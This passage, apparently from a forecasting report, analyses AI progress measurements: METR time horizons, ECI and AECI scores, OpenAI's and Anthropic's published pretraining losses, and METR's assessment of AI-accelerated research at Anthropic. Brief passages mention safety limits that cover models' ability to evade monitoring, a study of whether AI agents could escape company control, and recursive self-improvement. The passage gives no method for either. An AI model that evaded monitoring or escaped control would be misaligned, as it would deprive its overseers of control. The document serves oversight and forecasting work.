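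Developers often offer several versions of a model, and the measured rate of improvement can depend heavily on which versions are compared. OpenAI's standard version gained 8.7 ECI points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a rate of 12 points a year. Its Pro version, which uses more computation on each answer, gained 11.4 points between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, a rate of 21 points a year. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day, but their scores differ by 3 points, as much as the frontier usually gains in two and a half months.

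Test conditions can change a model's score. When METR moved its old tasks to new evaluation software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR also limits how many tokens a model may use on a task. In outside tests of Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills, performance was still improving as the model approached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

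METR's tasks are also now too easy to measure the best models reliably. The new edition of the task set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours has a 95% interval of 2.8 to about 12 hours. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

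*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses AECI scores, which closely tracked earlier models' time horizons, to estimate the horizons METR would measure. It predicts 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not check either figure properly, because its longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. The predicted horizons for 80% success, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, are short enough to measure, so the 80% horizon is a better target for a forecaster who wants a prediction METR can check.

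METR says its list does not include all of the most capable models, and at the time of the May update it had no horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The highest published horizon can stay flat for months because METR has not measured the models that would raise it.

When a trend's slope changes, outsiders usually can't tell whether compute or methods caused the change. Costa's audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026 found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems it covered, including every closed system released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. A forecaster could fit a relation between compute and time horizon to the few systems with both, but those systems are mostly old and come from a few developers.

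Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record came from METR's time-horizon measurements. These results share tasks and scoring methods, so a flaw in either could affect many of them. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale between two editions of METR's test would require about 31 systems to take both, but only seven in the audit had done so.

### Higher running costs

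Part of the progress in scores may come from spending more on running the models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the cost of the best time-horizon results has plausibly been growing exponentially. If costs and horizons grow at the same rate, the cost of AI relative to human labour stays the same. If costs grow faster, the best systems become less competitive with people, and developers may be unable to keep paying for the same rate of progress.

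Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks cost more for people as well as for AI. If running an AI costs $10 for a task that takes a person one hour and $20 for a task that takes two, the cost per hour of human work is the same. The trend would be harder to sustain if developers needed ever more computation to complete tasks of the same length. In a related post, Redwood Research concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from such unsustainable spending.

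Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with Ord that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast, so the extra expense may not last long.

Whether the spending can continue for years matters less in a forecast of a few months. A developer can raise its next score by letting the model use more computation on each task, even without training a better one. The forecast should therefore state the model version and computation budget, or at least compare only standard versions. Otherwise, the 3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro could be mistaken for two and a half months of progress.

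### How wide the forecast should be

Epoch AI publishes a trend line and a 90% interval for the next record score. To calculate the interval, it refits the line to 500 resampled sets of ECI scores and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. The last record in the data is Fable 5's 162.5, from 9 June 2026. If the next record comes on 12 November, about five months later, the line gives a score of 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

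The predicted gain is 5.5 points, with an interval of 2.0 to 11.6. A return to the old rate of 6 points a year would give a score of 165.0, which is inside the interval, and doubling the present rate to 28 points a year would give 174.4, which is just outside it. Even an accurate measurement of the next model would therefore be weak evidence about whether progress had slowed or sped up.

The interval applies only to a model that sets a record. By 13 August the trend line had reached 164.5, but no model in the data had beaten Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 0.9 points below it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.4 points below it. Epoch AI's fit leaves out models that don't set records, so a pause in new records does not lower the line until another model sets one. Someone forecasting one developer's next release also has to allow for lower scores.

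The calculation also assumes that the trend continues. In April 2026, the upper end of the interval was about 4.6 points above the trend line. If AECI and ECI points were equally large, an interval of that width would have included Opus 4.7 but missed Mythos Preview. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a six-point jump before November should put the probability of a score above 174.1 at nearly 10%, not 5%. To keep that probability at 5%, they would have to raise the upper end to about 176.

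## Loss records published by developers

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its main models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own record on 4 December. Developers had rarely shared such figures before, so outsiders had to forecast from benchmark scores, which combine the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. The two records cover only pretraining, but they include models that the companies had not released, so they show some of the gains made in private.

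### OpenAI's record

In a post, Pachocki reported log-perplexity, another name for loss, on OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the best recent models. The table adds four models from the oaoage article and converts each loss to e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gave the correct next token.

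| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 41.6% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking maths results | about 0.76 | 46.8% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 49.7% to 50.7% |

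At a loss of 0.693, the typical probability is one half. Nothing special has to happen at that point. OpenAI's expectation is more speculative than a forecast of the loss itself. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki published the record mainly to encourage shared safety standards. According to Kaplan, the proposal is for developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's progress, a concern that keeps most developers from publishing such records.

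The record also looked much better in November 2026 than it would have a year earlier, when it would have shown almost no progress since GPT-4. If developers are more willing to publish after a large gain, published records will show faster progress than private ones.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The next table applies both rates to a five-month private interval, starting from a loss of 0.90. The last column estimates how much more effective compute the developer would need, using the 2020 power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor.

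| Yearly rate | Fall in five months | New loss | Typical probability | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.891 | 41.0% | 1.2× |
| 0.156 | 0.065 | 0.835 | 43.4% | 4.5× |

A forecaster who used the old rate just after the break would have predicted only a seventh of the gain. The choice of rate matters even more in the range that OpenAI is waiting for. A developer would take less than five months to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, but 2.7 years at the old one.

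The old rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023. As thezvi points out, it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better in between. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. At the end of 2025, an outsider could have described the record as either a slow decline or a large drop followed by a plateau.

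The estimated size of the break therefore depends on how one fits the earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times the earlier rate. The date of the break is also uncertain, because OpenAI finished pretraining each model before releasing it. The improvement behind a break in February 2026 must have come earlier, perhaps in 2025. Including the unreleased model, which has an evaluation date instead of a later release date, would have made the recent decline look steeper.

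### Why a faster fall is surprising

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which loss falls as a power law in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, reducing loss from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 3.4 doublings of compute, and reducing it from 0.80 to 0.70 takes 3.9. A developer whose effective compute grows at a constant rate should therefore see its loss fall a little more slowly each year.

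For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must double at least seven times as often, whatever the exponent in the scaling law. Under this law, the loss can fall faster only if the developer suddenly adds much more compute, finds better methods much faster, or both.

The earlier plateau is at least as strange as the break. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods increase efficiency sixfold a year, which would multiply effective compute by 2.1 in five months. If a developer also quadrupled its actual compute every year, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.8 over the same period. The table gives 1.2 before the break and 4.5 after it, so OpenAI's pretraining looks closer to normal after February 2026 than before. The comparison is rough because the exponent comes from old experiments on ordinary text and the sixfold estimate also includes improvements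 in later training.

The published losses come without training compute figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each change came from larger runs. Cotra and Denain discuss what other data would help, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lay on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs would explain the break. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have improved its methods or its data.

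### Explanations for the break

Research itself may have become faster, partly because researchers now use AI. thezvi thinks the record should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. Better training data may be a good target for automated research. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that AI researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results.

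Most of the research speed-up that OpenAI predicts is still to come. Pachocki wrote that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in maths, was conceivable as soon as 2027. That series cannot explain a fall in loss that began in early 2026, though a smaller, earlier speed-up might.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) proposed a less dramatic explanation and criticised METR for leaving it out. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By this account, OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements it had collected in the meantime, and used computing power it had previously been unable to put into pretraining.

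From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for at least one larger run after Spud, or several that overlapped. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but regards it as the explanation to accept unless someone offers a better one.

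The size of the fall is also plausible. Under the same power law, going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 29 times the effective compute. In the Patel and Han experiments, public data and recipes improved by an average factor of 1.9 a year, so two years of delayed improvements would provide a factor of 3.6, and larger runs would have to provide the remaining factor of 8. At the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues, two years of better methods alone would provide a factor of 36. OpenAI could have produced the whole fall without any increase in the speed of research.

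More compute and better methods may also reinforce each other. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a model design saves about a tenth of the compute in a small run and three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times as large. If OpenAI had collected such methods during the plateau, their full benefit would have appeared only when it made larger runs. An outsider would then have seen one sudden improvement, with no way to tell how much came from hardware and how much from research.

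These explanations lead to different forecasts. If gw is right, the backlog will run out and the loss should eventually fall more slowly again, unless OpenAI keeps enlarging its runs. If research has become permanently faster, the new rate could continue or increase. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the loss was still falling then. But gw's account allows for several steps of scaling up, so one more model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

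### Possible faults in the measurement

The test might also explain part of the curve's shape. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token. With these invented numbers, GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05, but the uncorrected chart would show an improvement of less than 0.01.

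An error like this would make the plateau look too flat and the later break too large. It could not produce the fall in 2026, because OpenAI changed the tokenizer two years earlier.

Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small. thezvi doubts that the small sample explains the break. All the models were tested on the same files, so a few unusually hard ones would raise every model's loss but have less effect on the differences between models.

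A small sample of one company's code could still be unrepresentative. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from choosing how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would improve faster on a test made of code than on other text. Losses on several fixed sets of text would show whether this had happened.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's record provides a partial check, since the company uses its own models and code. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the record begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones and a considerably higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

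Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare only the slopes. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Anthropic also saw some acceleration, on different data, so a fault in OpenAI's test is less likely to explain the whole break. Anthropic had no comparable plateau to recover from, which supports gw's account of a delay at OpenAI, but that delay does not explain why Anthropic sped up too. It seems most likely that progress accelerated somewhat at both companies and that OpenAI was also catching up.

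Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. 机器之心 reports that people had often assumed more. An outsider who assumed 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that took 10^26 would have attributed too much of its ability to compute and underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by a factor of three.

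### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o and a score of 142.5, so OpenAI raised the score by more than 15 points with no measurable change in how well the base model predicted code.

GPT-4.5 improved mainly through pretraining. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to a gain of less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher.

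Loss cannot register such gains because developers measure it by having the base model assign a probability to the next token immediately, without first working through the problem. Pachocki notes that reasoning in intermediate steps does not reduce a model's perplexity. It does help the model solve a hard maths problem or find a bug. But RL may not be the only cause of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more RL, reasoning tokens and more computation per answer within the same few months.

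Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more critical of basing a limit on it. Loss does not account for RL, and it depends on details that a developer can change, such as the training setup and the evaluation format. A limit would also encourage developers to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers under such a limit could use the intervening time to find better ways to train.

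Anthropic instead wants to combine several measures, which according to oaoage would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. A limit based only on loss would make published losses less useful to forecasters, because developers would have a reason to improve their models in ways that leave the loss unchanged.

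### Why the capability scores show no break in 2026

If the relation between loss and capability had stayed the same as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a 0.065 fall in loss would have added about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in five months. Reasoning models usually gain under 6 points in that time. But neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in trend in early 2026.

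Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The balance between progress in this skill and progress in pretraining has varied among OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use a flexible number of tokens, so they reflect both kinds of progress.

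Suppose a developer gained 14 index points in one year, 1 from pretraining and 13 from better use of long answers. The next year it gained another 14, 8 from pretraining and 6 from better use of long answers. A chart of the index would show a straight line, although the gain from pretraining was eight times as large in the second year.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its research reports. The hypothesis requires that progress in using long answers slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. The two changes could be connected, because a developer that moves staff and chips to pretraining has fewer left for RL. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company divided its resources.

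A smaller break in the capability trend might also be too recent to detect. Individual ECI scores are uncertain by two or three points, and even a doubling of the rate of improvement would add only about six points beyond the trend in five months. Developers also need time to apply RL to a better base model. Anthropic's November model improved a lot on both measures, which fits the idea that lower loss eventually brings higher scores, but it is a single model and Anthropic may also have changed the RL stage.

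Earlier speed-ups in capability growth came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once and then stayed about the same.

nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should be due to AI assistance, as many people believe, when it could be large-scale RL arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Sparse and noisy scores make the dates uncertain. But for OpenAI the contrast is large enough to matter. Its capability scores sped up in 2024, while its loss was flat, and its loss sped up in 2026, while the capability index kept rising at about the same rate.

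### Forecasting with these records in 2024 and 2025

An outsider who had seen OpenAI's losses in mid-2024 could have forecast o3's loss almost exactly by predicting no change from GPT-4o. But they might also have concluded that OpenAI was making little progress, and missed a 22-point gain in capability. By late 2025, the losses and the reasoning models' benchmark scores together would have made it clear that OpenAI's recent progress came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, which the scores alone did not show.

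The record would have been a poor basis for predicting 2026. Extending the line from the end of 2025 gives a fall of about 0.009 in five months, and extending the plateau since GPT-4 gives an even smaller one. Many people thought at the time that pretraining had stopped producing gains, and OpenAI's losses would have seemed to confirm that view.

Anthropic's record would have corrected that impression. Its loss was still falling in 2025, so the plateau at OpenAI was not a general limit of pretraining. An outsider with both records could have guessed that OpenAI had room to catch up and might improve suddenly once it solved its problems with large runs. To tell when that would happen, the outsider would also have needed the new base model's loss while the model was still private, months before the release that put it on METR's chart.

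## Outside assessors with access to unreleased models

METR, an outside organisation, had a small group of staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they saw the company's figures for unreleased models. METR examined whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and how much of any change was due to AI doing part of the research. It published its assessment on 5 November.

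### What METR saw

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts of a future model's results, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

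According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore analysed Anthropic's own scores, although it could ask the company's researchers what the scores meant.

Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. METR could use that date to place a model that was never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The internal date reflects the state of development better than a release date does, though it still falls some time after training ends.

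METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Anthropic could also change the scope of the work, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

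### The estimate of 1.9

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic looks for a change of pace by fitting two connected lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

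The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. The table applies METR's ratios to that earlier rate over a five-month private interval.

| Analysis | Ratio of new to old rate | AECI gain in five months |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 7.0 |
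| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 12.1 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 17.8 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 18.4 |

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa attributes the wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, to changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and says METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because calculating an index requires estimating how much harder the unsolved tasks are than the solved ones. If the unsolved tasks are much harder, solving a few more of them counts as a large gain. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models' scores depend on a shrinking number of hard tasks.

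METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Outsiders can't recompute the AECI to see which is right.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a program or a person can clearly grade the result, and it is based partly on non-public evidence.

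### One jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about six points above the earlier trend. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that this was a single step followed by progress at the old rate, though he accepts that one could argue for it from the public models alone. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change in slope more plausible.

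An example with round numbers shows why later models matter so much. Suppose the old rate was 15 points a year. In the first case, a 6-point jump comes after six months, and the old rate continues. In the second, the same jump occurs, but the rate then rises to 1.63 times the old one. In the third, the rate is 29 points a year from the start, with no jump.

| Months since October 2025 | Jump only | Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 29 points a year throughout |
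|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| 12 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

In April, the differences between these cases were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so nobody could have told them apart. By October, the first and last were 8 points apart. An outsider with access to only the public models would see only the months when the difference was still small.

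The factor of 1.63 in the middle column comes from dprkay, who used Claude to redraw METR's chart without the Sonnet models, which are a smaller line. dprkay then fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope, and this fit matched the data quite well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, the factor is 1.69. dprkay therefore thinks METR's evidence refutes a jump alone but not a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay guesses that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

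The two explanations give similar forecasts for an outsider predicting from October 2026. A factor of 1.63 predicts a gain of 10.4 points over the next five months, compared with 12.1 points at METR's factor of 1.9. The explanations differ more about the past year, because part of that year's gain came from a jump that may not happen again.

Each of these lines is based on only a few models, and some may not be independent. METR's chart labels the unreleased models with numbers. dprkay thinks Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are other checkpoints of public models. If so, they add little new evidence about the trend. dprkay also guesses from Model 4's high score and the timing that it is a successor to Mythos.

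A line fitted to the Opus models alone is another reason for caution. It rises by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29 from a higher level. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so one of the slopes has to change. Perhaps the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos, in which case they can't keep improving at their recent rate.

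### Reinforcement learning arriving late

Another objection concerns the usual explanation for the steeper slope rather than the slope itself. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL simply reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. The break in Anthropic's scores also appears in the public index, so it can be seen without internal models. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to help from coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did, and it is not.

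METR's public evidence doesn't settle what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but a company can adopt a new training method without adding compute any faster. Like nostalgebraist, METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. They disagree about October 2026, when METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

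A slow period before the break could also exaggerate the change. If Anthropic's normal rate before October 2025 was 20% higher than the rate estimated from the scores, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Of the eleven staff researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as an explanation, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

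Later results should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's acceleration was mostly a late start with RL, its capability scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is mainly responsible, they should accelerate again as the models get better at research, and OpenAI's scores should speed up too. Over the next five months, though, both explanations predict a gain near the new rate.

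### How much AI speeds up research

From METR's figures, we can estimate that the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. The increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.9, and subtracting 80% of that, or 0.72, from 1.9 leaves 1.18.

To raise the overall rate that much, AI must speed up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

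1. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at the old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). If methods contributed two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers' labour has to rise 4 to 9 times.
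3. A company that finds improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster. After several months of this, Cotra thinks, the speed-up in labour may have to be about 10 times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, but that figure could be much higher or lower. Employees voted with emoji, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure how often a quickly written experiment then has to wait for computing power.

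One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

The third step is a form of diminishing returns. AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, unless the company adds people or compute faster than before. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. New ideas may still get harder to find, but METR expected other gains to make up for it. Readers can't check how long that will hold, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

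### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions, its estimates from the AECI, and the poll answers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also saw material it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

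Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is strongest for estimates that reveal which methods work. It is weaker for the forecast of a future model's score, which would tell competitors less about how to build the model. Outsiders would also most like to have that forecast, because it is the company's own prediction of the result of a period of private development. Anthropic could still publish it after releasing the model, so that readers could check its accuracy.

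Readers can redraw the AECI chart with different trend lines, as dprkay did, and compare it with the public index, but they can't check the 80% attributed to AI or METR's confidence that compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them.

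Redactions had mattered less in an assessment earlier in the year. Four companies, including Anthropic, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of whether AI agents inside a company might escape its control. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A developer can probably discuss its safeguards without helping competitors much, but an explanation of why its research is going faster may show them how to speed up their own.

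Access can also reveal mistakes in what a company has already published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own tests of the model. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Readers of the November assessment have to rely on such judgements for its most important findings.

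### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. It was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a reader who works in cybersecurity. According to the post, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best tests of research tasks.

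In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

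Both versions were accurate, but "less than two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a news report from the day of publication, said only that the work was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, so its readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra reads the policy, Anthropic crosses that threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already had. In its separate review of the risk report, METR also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning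 threshold.

### What outsiders had expected

Many outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That is between a sixth and a third of the increase in METR's figure of 1.9, or between a fifth and two fifths of the part that METR attributes to AI. But METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, so Greenblatt's upper estimate could still prove correct.

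In the spring, outsiders had also doubted the Anthropic staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that everything the staff do had sped up fourfold. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. METR later also found that other factors played a large role in the early acceleration, which is consistent with Todd's conclusion.

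Some published estimates were closer. Kwa (2026) had concluded in July that coding agents more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the assessment, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for a Haiku model reported about 1.7. Including the newest internal models brought the estimate to 1.9. An outsider who followed these documents would have been only slightly surprised by the assessment, and Mowshowitz writes that he was not surprised at all.

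### From finished training to release

OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing the model and improving its behaviour before releasing it on 14 March 2023.

For Mythos Preview in 2026, the known delay is much shorter: 42 days from first internal use to announcement. The two delays start from different events, and a company may finish training a model some time before employees begin to use it. But as much progress can happen during a short delay as during a long one if progress is faster. The next table shows each delay multiplied by a yearly rate of progress.

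| Case | Delay | Assumed yearly rate | Progress during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from training to release | About 7 months | 6 ECI points | 3.5 points |
| Mythos Preview, from internal use to announcement | 42 days | 29 AECI points | 3.3 points |
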